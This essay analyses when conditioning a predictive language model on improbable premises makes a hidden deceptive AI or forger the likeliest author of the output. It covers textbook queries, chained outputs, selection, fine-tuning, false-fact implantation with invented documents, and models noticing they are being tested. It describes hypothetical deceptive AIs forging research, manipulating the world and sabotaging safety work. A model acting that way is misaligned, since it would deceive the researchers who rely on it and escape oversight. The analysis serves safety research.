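A predictor receives most of its observations from the world, and a theorem protects it there. Suppose the intended hypothesis is true. The chance of observing x is then P(x | I), and the amplification factor for x is P(x | M)/P(x | I). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible x gives the average factor:

Σ P(x | I) × P(x | M) / P(x | I) = Σ P(x | M) ≤ 1

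Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) give this proof in *Bayes, E-values and Testing*. Large factors must therefore be rare. If the factor were at least K with probability greater than 1/K, those cases alone would bring the average above 1.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a stronger result in his 1939 thesis. If the intended hypothesis is true, the probability that the factor *ever* reaches K, even in an endless sequence of observations, is at most 1/K. Shafer and colleagues explain this as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and never risks more than he has. He bets on each observation according to the rival hypothesis's forecasts, at the odds the intended hypothesis implies. His fortune in dollars always equals the factor. If the intended hypothesis is true, the odds are fair, so his chance of ever holding a thousand dollars is at most one in a thousand.

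If a predictor only watches the real world, a manipulated hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million has at most about one chance in a million of ever reaching even odds. Ville's bound applies to all moments at once, so it holds even if users wait for a bad moment to use the predictor. Conventional significance tests lack this protection. Polson and colleagues recall the statistician I. J. Good's complaint that a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant is sure to succeed eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

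Ville's inequality limits how often real data are misleading, but not how often people make up misleading data, so a user can get around the limit by supposing an observation. Polson and colleagues use the example of a coin that comes up heads 14 times in 20 flips. This result is about 5.2 times as likely with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as with a fair coin, a modest factor that a fair coin will produce now and then. But a user could also type "suppose all twenty flips came up heads", which raises the factor to 1.4²⁰, or about 840. A fair coin produces that result about once in a million series of twenty flips, while the user gets the factor of 840 every time he types the sentence.

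Typing that sentence teaches the user nothing about the coin, so it should not change his opinion of it. Likewise, a query about a miraculous textbook is no evidence that a hidden AI exists. The predictor estimates what would probably follow if someone really saw what the query describes, and "a forgery" may be the right answer. The harm comes when people use the continuation as though it described the work of honest researchers.

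In an intermediate case, a user shows the predictor a real observation that was selected for being extraordinary. Such an observation can still mislead the predictor, because Ville's bound applies to the whole record in the order it arrived. If someone searches a million independent records and presents only the strangest one, the chance of a misleading factor can be up to a million times higher.

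### Harmless explanations gain weight too

We have compared only two hypotheses so far, but a query that counts against the intended one can favour any of its rivals. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses a real case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Experimenters reported that Gloria Stewart had guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100. With a one in five chance of guessing each card, the expected number of correct guesses is 7,420, with a standard deviation of about 77. Her score was nearly 26 standard deviations above that, and by the binomial formula, the surprise of getting exactly that score by chance is about 460 bits.

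Jaynes was not persuaded that she was telepathic. Several other explanations, including deception, would account for the report just as well, and he considered each of them more plausible beforehand. Luck had become very improbable, and the probability it lost went to whichever remaining explanation had the largest product of prior and likelihood. He added that a still more sensational score would only have strengthened his belief in deception. Similarly, asking a predictor for a still more impressive textbook can make manipulation a more likely explanation for the textbook.

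Many of the alternatives a predictor would consider are harmless. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a good title for an April Fools' post. A video that subtly breaks the laws of physics may be a scene from an animated film. Training data also probably contains prompts that people wrote for other models, so a very odd input may be another such prompt, and the best continuation would then be more of the prompt.

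These explanations take weight from both the manipulated hypothesis and the intended one. Suppose that, for some query about a textbook, the prior weight times the probability of the observation is one in 100,000 for fiction, one in a million for a hidden AI and one in a billion for honest research. Fiction then gets 91% of the posterior, the hidden AI 9% and honest research about 0.01%. The answer will probably be a joke, which is useless but not very harmful.

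The user recognizes the joke and tries again. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that rule out fiction, such as the same textbook still being online on several days other than April 1, technical reviews, news articles and cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers. They expect this to solve the problem in the long run. Suppose these observations have a probability of one in a thousand if the textbook is fiction and one in ten if honest researchers wrote it, and that a hidden AI would be certain to supply them.

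| Explanation | Weight before the additions | Share | Probability of the additions | Weight after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Hidden AI | 1 in a million | 9% | 1 | 1 in a million | 99% |
| Honest research | 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% |

The additions removed the fiction, as the user wanted, but they barely raised the probability of honest research, while the probability of a manipulated answer rose from 9% to 99%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Details that are hard for a joker to fake and easy for a powerful agent will always favour the agent over the joker. They help the intended hypothesis only if it was already more probable than the agent.

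Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that keeps predicting longer prompts, or its own output, is of little use, so companies that sell such models will have to remove these harmless rival hypotheses whether or not they care about safety. Companies have no similar commercial reason to remove hypotheses about a hidden AI, because that AI's answers would look excellent. Making a predictor a better product could therefore remove much of its accidental protection against those hypotheses.

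One harmless alternative is a version of the intended hypothesis in which other parts of the world differ too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor conditioned on extraordinary research today might infer differences the query doesn't mention, for example that the whole field is further along. This would limit how improbable the query can be. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a world in which alignment research began decades earlier, and researchers in that world have a one in 100 chance of a full solution by now, then p is at least one in a million, however unlikely a full solution seems in our own world. With the table's prior weight, that would keep the probability of manipulation at or below about 50%.

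How much this helps depends on what information the predictor already has. If its training data covers when the field began and what it had achieved, and it treats that data as settled history, it gives almost no weight to a world in which those things went differently. Any difference would have to be in something the data left open. As with the earthquake that explained one researcher's move, more information rules out the ordinary explanations first.

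### A religion or a hidden AI

People were debating two such explanations before anyone wrote down the odds. In 2022, a reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* pointed out that the imagined researchers of the next two thousand years would be in much the same position as we are and would want to run their own simulations. The prompt could forbid simulations, but the reader expected that to produce strange behaviour. Jermyn guessed that a world without simulations would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which "definitely looks weird but shouldn't stop them from solving alignment".

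The reader thought a different world more likely, one where a deceptive AI took over a few years ago and is now putting the world "through a bunch of weird dances" so that we will simulate it and let it copy itself into our world. The general principle was that futures that are very unlikely given the world as we know it tend to get more of their probability from other pasts. Some of those pasts are safe, like the religious one, but the reader suspected that almost all are dangerous. The reader also cited the argument that the Solomonoff prior can be manipulated.

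Jermyn replied that description length was irrelevant. A trained model gets its prior from petabytes of data, and he saw no reason for that prior to favor short descriptions over things that are likely to happen in the world. Apart from that, he asked why an AI manipulating the world should be a more likely explanation than people happening to do something odd.

His first point weakens one source of manipulation. Without a preference for short programs, the main reason to give weight to simulators in a universe with very simple laws disappears, although Matolcsi argues that a large number of simulations could make up for the loss. But the AI in the reader's story lives in the predicted world, and a model could learn to give it prior weight from those same petabytes of data, which include a lot of writing about deceptive AI. The odds formula is the same wherever P(M) comes from, so changing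 the prior moves the improbability limit but doesn't change the amplification.

The reader's principle also needs correcting. An improbable observation raises the odds of another past relative to the present world only if that past makes the observation more probable, and the thousand coin flips show that a strange observation may favour no other past. A hidden AI has no obvious interest in abolishing simulations. It would abolish them if it expected people like Jermyn to ask for a world without them, and the reader's story gives it that motive. If it did not expect the question, a ban on simulations would be as unlikely under its rule as under anyone else's.

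Jermyn's question therefore has no general answer, because the answer depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns. Suppose it gives one chance in 10,000 to a religion of this kind becoming dominant, one in ten to that religion banning simulations, and one in ten to it still supporting alignment research. Together, these give the religious world a probability of one in a million. If the predictor gives a hidden AI one chance in a million of existing and one in a hundred of arranging this particular ban, the religion is 100 times more likely. If it gives the AI one chance in a thousand of existing and one in ten of arranging the ban, the AI is 100 times more likely. Neither pair of numbers is absurd, and they differ mostly in how likely such an AI is to exist already.

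Within weeks, Jermyn had moved towards the reader's view. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, which he published on July 21, 2022, lists conditioning on a very unlikely world as one of two main ways to end up with a deceptive AI in the prediction, along with asking about the distant future. One of his examples is a seemingly perfect solution to alignment appearing next year. Another is a world in which researchers never query generative models, which is close to the ban on simulations he had earlier thought harmless. He now wrote that a predictor might well explain such a world by an AI manipulating it.

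He kept a milder form of the religion, one that "sees dignity only in the fruits of human work" and draws effort away from AI research. But he wanted the predicted history to include other events first that would make advanced AI very unlikely during the period in question. This protects against an AI built later in the predicted history. If the AI exists from the start and can arrange both the religion and the earlier events, their order makes no difference, because conditioning on both multiplies the AI's odds by one over their joint probability.

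Jermyn thought small changes were still safe, such as researchers spending more time on the most important parts of the problem, or the United States banning exports of designs for machine learning chips. His view is consistent with the formula as long as hidden AIs are rare. A condition with a natural probability of one in ten multiplies the odds by at most ten, which raises a prior weight of one in a million to no more than about one in 100,000. If a predictor already assigns a 1% probability to a hidden AI, the same condition could raise it to about 9%.

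## How different kinds of query add surprise

The surprise of a query is the sum of the surprises of its parts, each measured given the parts before it. If a user supposes an event with probability 1/8 and then another that would follow it half the time, the query carries 3 + 1 = 4 bits of surprise. Clauses that users add for safety count too. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post from 2022, suggests telling the predictor that the imagined researcher doubts he is living in a simulation, so that he behaves normally. The post acknowledges that this adds another condition and could move the predicted world further from the one the training data describe. Users can look for such conditions in a prompt's wording, but surprise also comes from steps that hardly look like conditions, such as keeping the best of several answers.

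### A breakthrough today or in thirty years

If a query asks for a full solution to alignment dated decades from now instead of today, both honest researchers and hostile AIs have more time to act. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers under two forecasts. The AI columns give the probability that a hostile AI exists by the date and publishes a false solution, and the odds compare this with the probability that honest research produces a solution.

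| Date of the solution | Honest research | AI, if hostile AIs are likely to come | Odds | AI, if they are unlikely to come | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 to 1 | 1 in a million | 1,000 to 1 |
| In 5 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 |
| In 30 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 100 |

Under the first forecast, the improbability limit falls from 20 bits today to 10 bits in five years and about 2 bits in thirty. The query's surprise falls faster, so the odds improve, but a forgery remains more likely than honest success throughout. A later date helps only if it raises the chance of honest success by a larger factor than the chance of a forgery. If the chance of honest success were only 1 in 100 after thirty years, the odds against it would worsen from 10 to 1 today to 20 to 1. Hubinger and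 colleagues take no position on whether users should ask about the present or the future.

Putting a future date in the prompt may also fail to move the prediction into the future. A predictor that has never received data from 2050 may assign a higher probability to somebody today having written the document and put "2050" on it. The user then believes she has asked about the future, but she has made a present-day query, with all its surprise. Hubinger and colleagues saw hints of this in a version of GPT-3.5, which often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The results were erratic, since the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when dated 2100, and they drew only a weak conclusion.

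As remedies, they suggest either training the predictor on documents in date order, so that it always forecasts later text from earlier text, or labelling every training document with its genuine date and web address, so that a user can condition on the label. The label is still an observation, so a predictor that suspects mislabelling will give some weight to the possibility that the date is false.

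### A past that contradicts the record

Queries that change history add surprise because they contradict data the predictor already has. Suppose a predictor has data up to the end of 2019 and gives a nuclear war in 2020 a probability of 1 in 200. Conditioning on news of that war adds about 8 bits of surprise. If the same predictor has data up to 2022, it has also received many documents from 2020 onwards that describe a world without the war. If each of a hundred such documents would have been only half as likely had the war happened, independently of the others, together they add another 100 bits of surprise to the same query.

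The calculation assumes that the hundred documents were all misleading by separate accidents. They could instead share a single cause, such as someone who forged the record or assembled the training data to hide the war. That would explain both the peaceful documents and the news of war. If the predictor gives such a forger a probability of one in a billion, this explanation requires 30 bits of surprise, compared with 100 for the accidents. A contradiction with the record therefore favours hypotheses in which someone manipulated the evidence, the kind users should fear. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the example of a war in 2020, say that the predictor might accept the counterfactual past as intended, but might also treat the query as fiction or infer that deceptive superintelligences had manipulated the past.

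Developers can avoid the contradiction by training only on data from before the change. An earlier cutoff also makes the predictor give less weight to the possibility that a superintelligence already exists, but it leaves the predictor with less data and less knowledge. Even then, the predictor's own existence may remain as later evidence. If it has information about its own size and design, it may treat its creation as a settled fact and make every history it imagines lead towards it. Jermyn's ban on machine learning research would contradict that fact as well.

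Another way is to alter the training data to agree with the premise. Hubinger and colleagues consider deleting the documents that contradict it, provided that the predictor doesn't learn to predict the deletions. Adding documents that support the premise has had some success in experiments. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, papers and other documents that took it for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they stated the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of twenty versions.

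Both prompting and training got the model to use the false facts in related tasks. When challenged or asked to reason from first principles, the model tended to abandon the facts from the prompt but kept most of those it had been trained on. A false report that a golfer had turned down a new league in 2022 was fairly easy to implant, although it contradicted the training data. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge were easier to dislodge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

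This ordering is roughly what we would expect from adding up the surprise, since a false isolated event contradicts far fewer documents than a false law of physics does. The tests measured whether the model's answers agreed with the false fact, so a model could pass them all and still explain the fact as the work of a forger.

### A random number that comes up right

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If traders read that the market will fall, they may sell and make it fall. To avoid this feedback, a user might ask what would happen if nobody read the predictor's output. Simply supposing that people ignore the predictor raises the problem Jermyn noticed, that a hidden AI may be the best explanation for such odd behaviour.

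Hubinger and colleagues propose a lottery instead. People commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's output if a quantum random number generator produces a certain value, and the user then conditions on that value. If the value comes up one time in 1,000, the condition adds about 10 bits of surprise. An AI inside the predicted world cannot influence the generator, so the value is equally likely whether or not such an AI is manipulating the observations, and conditioning on it doesn't change the odds of manipulation.

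But the user can condition only on what the generator displayed, and an AI might have tampered with the display. If the AI has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling the display, the matching probability is about 1.1% and the amplification factor is 11. Simulators can set the value, so their odds rise by a factor of up to 1,000. A factor of 1,000 would turn a prior weight of one in a million into about one in 1,000, and one in 1,000 into even odds.

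The people in the predicted world can make the same calculation. They have seen a convenient number come up, which is stronger evidence that they are in a simulation than most people get, and they may start to behave accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues add that the lottery might not remove the feedback, because other predictors in that world could forecast what the ignored output would have been, and people could act on those forecasts.

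### Chains of outputs

Suppose a user asks for a year of alignment research, pastes the result into a new prompt as though it already existed today, and asks for the next year's work. Each repetition adds surprise, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each pasted result has a probability of 1/4 given everything before it, ten of them add 20 bits of surprise. The odds of the hypothesis that an AI could have arranged the whole sequence then rise by a factor of about a million, enough to bring them from one in a million to even.

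Hubinger and colleagues point out that the improbability eventually stops compounding, when the predictor correctly predicts that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. This is not reassuring, because the most likely model of that kind might be misaligned.

The added bits come from moving the text to a new date. Continuing from text sampled from the predictor's own probabilities adds none on average, because the average posterior still equals the prior. A single report can therefore run to a thousand pages without changing the average chance that it comes from a manipulated hypothesis.

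The predictor can still become more committed to one hypothesis about the author. If it generates an early sentence that only a hostile author would have written, it will continue the report as that author would. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the general effect self-delusion, because the model treats its own output as evidence about the world. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats that guess as information about the menu.

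### Many separate samples

Users could divide the research into parts and ask for each in a separate query. In the example above, each of ten separate queries has a probability of 1/4, so each multiplies the odds of a one-in-a-million hypothesis by four. The risk is then about four in a million for each answer and about 40 in a million for all ten together, compared with roughly 50% for the chain. The advantage disappears if someone pastes all ten answers into one prompt as existing work, which is why Hubinger and colleagues think this approach rules out most schemes in which copies of a model split a problem and build on one another's results.

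Separate samples don't add to one another's surprise, but each gives the manipulated hypothesis another chance to appear. If each sample has a 1/1,000 chance of giving a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in 1,000 independent samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If the predictor itself assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the answer coming from a hostile AI, the samples are independent and the 63% risk applies. But the predictor may instead assign this a probability of 0 or 1, while its users don't know which and put the chance of the bad case at 1/1,000. Then either all the samples are bad or none are, and the risk stays at 0.1% however many are drawn.

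Taking a majority vote across similar samples would help in the first case, since a few bad answers would be outvoted. Hubinger and colleagues note that this works only if generating a bad answer is harmless in itself. For example, the vote would come too late if a generated text attacked the computer it appeared on.

### Selection and fine-tuning

A user who generates many answers and keeps the best is imposing a condition on the output, even without writing one. Any event that has probability r in a single answer has probability at most n × r in the best of n, because at least one of the n answers must contain it. Choosing the best of 100 therefore raises an event's probability by at most a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Manipulated text may well come close to this bound, since its author wants it to be chosen. If a manipulated answer appears one time in 1,000 and always gets the highest score,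 the user will read it in about 9.5% of selections from 100 answers and 63% of selections from 1,000.

No such bound holds for a user who keeps sampling until an answer passes a test, which is equivalent to conditioning on the answer passing. If one honest answer in 10,000 passes and every manipulated answer does, the odds that the answer is manipulated rise by a factor of 10,000, even if the prompt was ordinary. People who rewrite a prompt until the results look impressive are also selecting, usually without counting their attempts.

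Developers can build selection into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model to produce text that scores well on a learned measure of human approval, and usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of this training is

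π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the original probability of text x, r(x) is its score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the score as the likelihood. It is a soft condition because texts with low scores become less probable but not impossible.

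The amplification factor between two texts is exp(d/β), where d is their difference in score. If β is 0.1 and a manipulated text scores one point higher than an honest one, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, or 14 bits. A prompt with 10 bits of surprise would be well below the limit for a one-in-a-million hypothesis in the original model. After this fine-tuning, the same prompt could exceed that limit, because the total would be 24 bits.

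A weaker penalty means a smaller β and a larger factor. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the ideal model produces only the highest-scoring text, however improbable it was at first, so if that text is a forgery, the model will return it every time.

Real training only approximates the formula. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know when fine-tuning conditions the original predictor and when it produces something that is no longer a predictor. In the second case, accounting for the surprise would be little help in judging the system's safety.

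### Setting a premise instead of observing it

All of these queries change the odds because the predictor infers possible causes from the premise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a different operation, called intervention and written do(c), which sets c from outside and cuts its links to its usual causes. In the earlier example, an empty bus stop lowered the commuter's estimated chance of a bus arriving in time from 81% to 45%. If she had sent the other passengers away herself, the empty stop would not have been evidence about the service, and her estimate should have stayed at 81%.

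If the manipulated and intended hypotheses differ in what causes c, setting c leaves their odds alone:

P(M | do(c)) / P(I | do(c)) = P(M) / P(I)

Treating a premise as an intervention instead of conditioning on it removes the amplification factor, however improbable the premise is. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge. If it picks box 1 and conditions on that choice, it becomes certain that the prize is there, because an expert would have opened box 1 only in that case. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability that box 1 holds the prize stays at one half.

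Another version of the comparison used five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. A model that imitated a fairly good player for twenty rounds while conditioning on its own moves settled on the best machine in one of three runs. When it treated its moves as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three.

Ortega and colleagues describe a planning error that also applies directly to queries about textbooks. When a planner conditions on reaching a goal and asks what actions led to it, the model treats the goal as evidence about the world, even though the planner chose it. A user who supposes that alignment has been solved makes the same mistake.

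Intervening on the solution would not give the user what she wants, though. Hubinger and colleagues note that discovering buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was there yesterday, so conditioning a predictor on the discovery could help locate it. If the user sets the discovery by intervention, the chest appears with no history, and the discovery provides no evidence of where treasure lies. Similarly, a textbook set by intervention has no authors whose work could have made it correct. Conditioning is useful because it lets the predictor infer causes from results, but the same inference can also raise the probability that a forger produced the result.

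Intervention is more promising for circumstances than for results, and Jermyn's history contains both. A user could set the ban on machine learning research and the money for alignment by intervention, so the predictor would not need to explain them. She would still have to condition on the announcement of a solution and the checks that confirm it, but these might be fairly likely after two thousand years of well-funded work. Most of the surprise would disappear, and a hidden AI that already existed would keep roughly its prior weight.

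To compute an intervention, a predictor needs to represent what causes what. Ortega and colleagues show that if the choice of box had determined where the prize went, the same intervention would have justified certainty. Ordinary training on recorded text doesn't supply this causal information, because the records leave out the reasons people acted as they did.

Ortega and colleagues describe a form of training that would teach a model not to treat its own actions as evidence. After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what he would have done, and the model learns from the expert's choice. In effect, an observed symbol and the same symbol set by intervention become two different inputs, so a history of three binary symbols has 64 possible versions instead of 8. The method needs an expert who can respond during training, and Ortega and colleagues considered learning the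 same thing from recordings alone an open problem.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures a related delusion by the KL divergence between the expert's informed choices and the model's uninformed ones. As a remedy, it proposes training first on recordings and then fine-tuning on the correct distribution. If a text predictor generates its own fine-tuning data, this could create a new problem. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training on AI output makes the model more likely to predict that an AI is the author.

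### Stating facts to Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the design by Bengio and colleagues that separates facts from claims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an earlier version with two parts. One generates theories about what causes what, and the other uses them to assign probabilities to answers to questions. The system observes what people say and treats the truth of their statements as a hidden cause to infer. Because its theories are causal, users could also ask it about situations that never occurred.

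A forger would lose one advantage if the user could condition on a fact itself instead of on reports of it. Suppose honest researchers have one chance in a billion of producing a correct textbook today. If the user conditions on reports of such a textbook, a hidden AI can match the query with certainty by faking the reports, and its odds rise by a factor of a billion. If she conditions on the textbook being correct, a false textbook no longer matches. A hidden AI might still publish a correct one to win trust. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, its odds rise by a factor of only 100,000.

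The remaining factor arises because the system still conditions on the fact, and an improbable fact shifts the predictor toward causes that would explain it, just as an improbable report does. Simulators could also make the fact true inside their simulation.

Conditioning on a counterfactual past still adds a lot of surprise too. The 2026 paper defines no answer for a context with zero probability given the data. But news of peace in 2020 would usually enter the data as claims, so a war that year would still be possible, though only if a great many sources had been wrong or dishonest.

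The paper does require one kind of intervention. The predictor must be able to answer what would happen if the system published a particular prediction, and supposing this is allowed to change its probabilities for the future but not for the past. Instead of using the random-number lottery, a user could set the system's output to "no prediction" and ask what follows, without adding any surprise. The paper does not require the predictor to learn interventions on other facts, such as a ban on research, though the causal theories might support them.

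The guarantee of caution also applies to the queries users typically ask. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries, and a query about a two-thousand-year ban on machine learning would be rare.

A statement labelled as a fact may also not mean to the predictor what it means to the user. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can reward true answers about things they observe, but cannot directly see what an opaque system believes about the rest. Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning of a factual statement to carry over, because one underlying fact can explain many separate reports, but acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

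Existing language models can learn a rough version of the same input. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on invented documents about many false facts, with a marked field before each document stating its fact. The aim was to make the model treat any new fact in that field as if it had learned it in its original training. The method came close to training separately on each fact in some tests and fell short in others, but the rate of belief kept rising with the number of training facts. Whether such a model would also keep its beliefs about a premise's causes unchanged probably depends on the invented documents. If they never attribute a surprising fact to a forger, the model may learn not to infer one.

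## Whether trained language models behave this way

The derivations so far describe an ideal predictor, but most people who query an AI system use a language model fine-tuned to act as an assistant. Such a model is not a pure predictor, because its training also rewarded answers that people approve of, whether or not they were the most likely continuation. Experiments on these models can still test parts of the argument, such as whether they weigh hypotheses by Bayes' rule and whether an implausible premise makes them infer an unusual cause. None of the experiments shows simulators influencing a model, and the researchers were not looking for that.

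### Dates and authors

The earliest evidence is anecdotal. Hubinger and colleagues found that the version of GPT-3.5 that often rejected newspaper articles dated after 2022 also accepted some with implausible dates. One reported the Democrats' success in midterm elections but was dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms. Another reported snow in New York and was dated July. The model can't have been checking the articles very closely against facts about the world, so it may have rejected the later dates for a much simpler reason than signs of forgery.

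In another trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave the model the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a few paragraphs about job losses and the misuse of AI to control people's thoughts. When they added "This article was written by", the model continued with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the heading, before any article, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have treated its own text as evidence about the author, much as a strong chess game is evidence that a computer played it. Hubinger and colleagues also considered that such a line late in an article might be typical of AI authors. They could not reproduce the output later, and OpenAI's fine-tuning may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

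Later models also reject dates, and in one case researchers traced this to the answers used in training. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied why Gemini models often reject the claim that a document is from 2026. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning and trained copies of it on the same 10,000 prompts with different sets of answers. The copy trained on answers from a newer Gemini model rejected the dates, while the copy trained on answers from the training data of Olmo, an open model, did not. Only a small part of the prompts mentioned dates, but using Gemini's answers for those prompts alone was enough to produce the behavior.

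A pure predictor might doubt a date because it has inferred which documents are likely to reach its training data, but Gemini's doubt came mostly from example answers. The GPT-3.5 model was also fine-tuned, so its treatment of later dates is weak evidence that predictors treat texts dated in the future as made up in the present.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) shows that an implausible date can also disrupt answers to unrelated questions. The experiments changed only the date in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose standard system prompt gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, setting today's date to 1941 lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 18.8 percentage points, and setting it to 1963 lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 20.8 points. Across two models, every date that lowered a test score by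 at least ten points also led to refusals or remarks about the date in 11% to 52% of the answers.

When the researchers changed the model's stated knowledge cutoff to 1900, so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, the losses shrank to zero and 5.2 points. The new prompt was no more believable as a description of the world, since the model plainly had information about events after 1900, but it no longer contradicted itself. This small model apparently responded to the contradiction between two neighbouring lines and hardly at all to the improbability of the whole premise, whereas an ideal predictor would have taken both into account.

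### How close in-context prediction comes to Bayes' rule

It is hard to tell whether a model handles ordinary text in a Bayesian way. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct posterior for natural language, so a model that looks Bayesian might be relying on learned rules of thumb. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) found that a formula derived from Bayes' rule fits how models' predictions improve as a prompt includes more examples, but that formulas unrelated to Bayes' rule fit equally well.

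Researchers have therefore turned to artificial tasks with a known answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with a wrong prior, but given enough flips they updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the prior. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which suggests that asserting a premise may not be enough to make a model adopt it.

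The argument about manipulated hypotheses depends on the predictor being able to switch from one kind of explanation to another. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested this ability in small networks of the type used in language models. Each training sequence came from a hidden rule that matched the numbers 0 to 15 with one another. In half of the sequences the rule was a shift, such as "add five and wrap around after 15", and in the rest it was an arbitrary one-to-one matching. An arbitrary rule rarely looks like a shift by chance, so three examples that fit a shift should raise the probability of a shift from 50% to 99.5%.

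A network with 2.8 million parameters, tiny by current standards, learned to do this with an average error of 0.04 in the probability of a shift. It also rejected the shift as soon as an example contradicted it. But when the researchers renamed the numbers at random in every sequence and supplied a key to the new names, the average error rose to 0.92. Networks up to 112 times larger hardly did better. An ideal predictor would have been unaffected, because the sequences still contained all the evidence, but the networks could not recognise the pattern in that form. A language model might likewise overlook a hypothesis that fits its prompt perfectly. When Dalal and colleagues gave the same kind of task to leading commercial models, the answers moved in the right direction but were roughly 55 times less accurate than the small network's on a coarse measurement.

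General-purpose models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave models a prompt containing everything needed to calculate the posterior. The models chose experiments, saw the results and stated their probabilities for the classes. Without reasoning, their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and one matched the Bayesian's performance throughout.

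A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a computer simulation, but it could not run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable program and got nearly the right posterior. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related events in separate conversations. In almost every category, more than half of the sets of answers contained contradictions. Contradictions were much rarer within a single conversation, at 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probability a model states therefore depends on what else is in its context, and there may be no fixed prior to measure.

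A correct inference can do harm only if it also affects the continuation. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on tasks in which evidence arrives over several turns. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, but this did not reliably improve their forecasts of what would happen next. A model might therefore infer that a forger wrote a document and still continue it as if it were honest research.

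These experiments provide little evidence about how models treat a hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a million. In the number task, both kinds of rule were equally common in training. In the protein task, the prompt listed every hypothesis, and the scoring treated any probability below one in a million as one in a million. Li and Teng's proof that a nearly ideal predictor can still make large errors on sources with little prior weight applies to such hypotheses, but no experiment has yet shown which way those errors go. The models also didn't have to think of the alternatives themselves, as they would if a prompt described a miraculous textbook without mentioning a hidden AI.

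### Unlikely scenarios and the suspicion of being tested

When developers test assistants in invented situations, the models often write, without being asked, that the situation looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is the best-measured case of a language model explaining an odd premise by supposing that someone arranged it, although here that someone is an ordinary human tester and the model is usually right.

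The odds formula shows why such a suspicion could be reasonable. Suppose one conversation in 100 is a test, and a dramatic scenario comes up in one test in 1,000 but in only one real conversation in ten million. Seeing that scenario multiplies the odds of a test by 10,000, from about 1:100 to about 100:1.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

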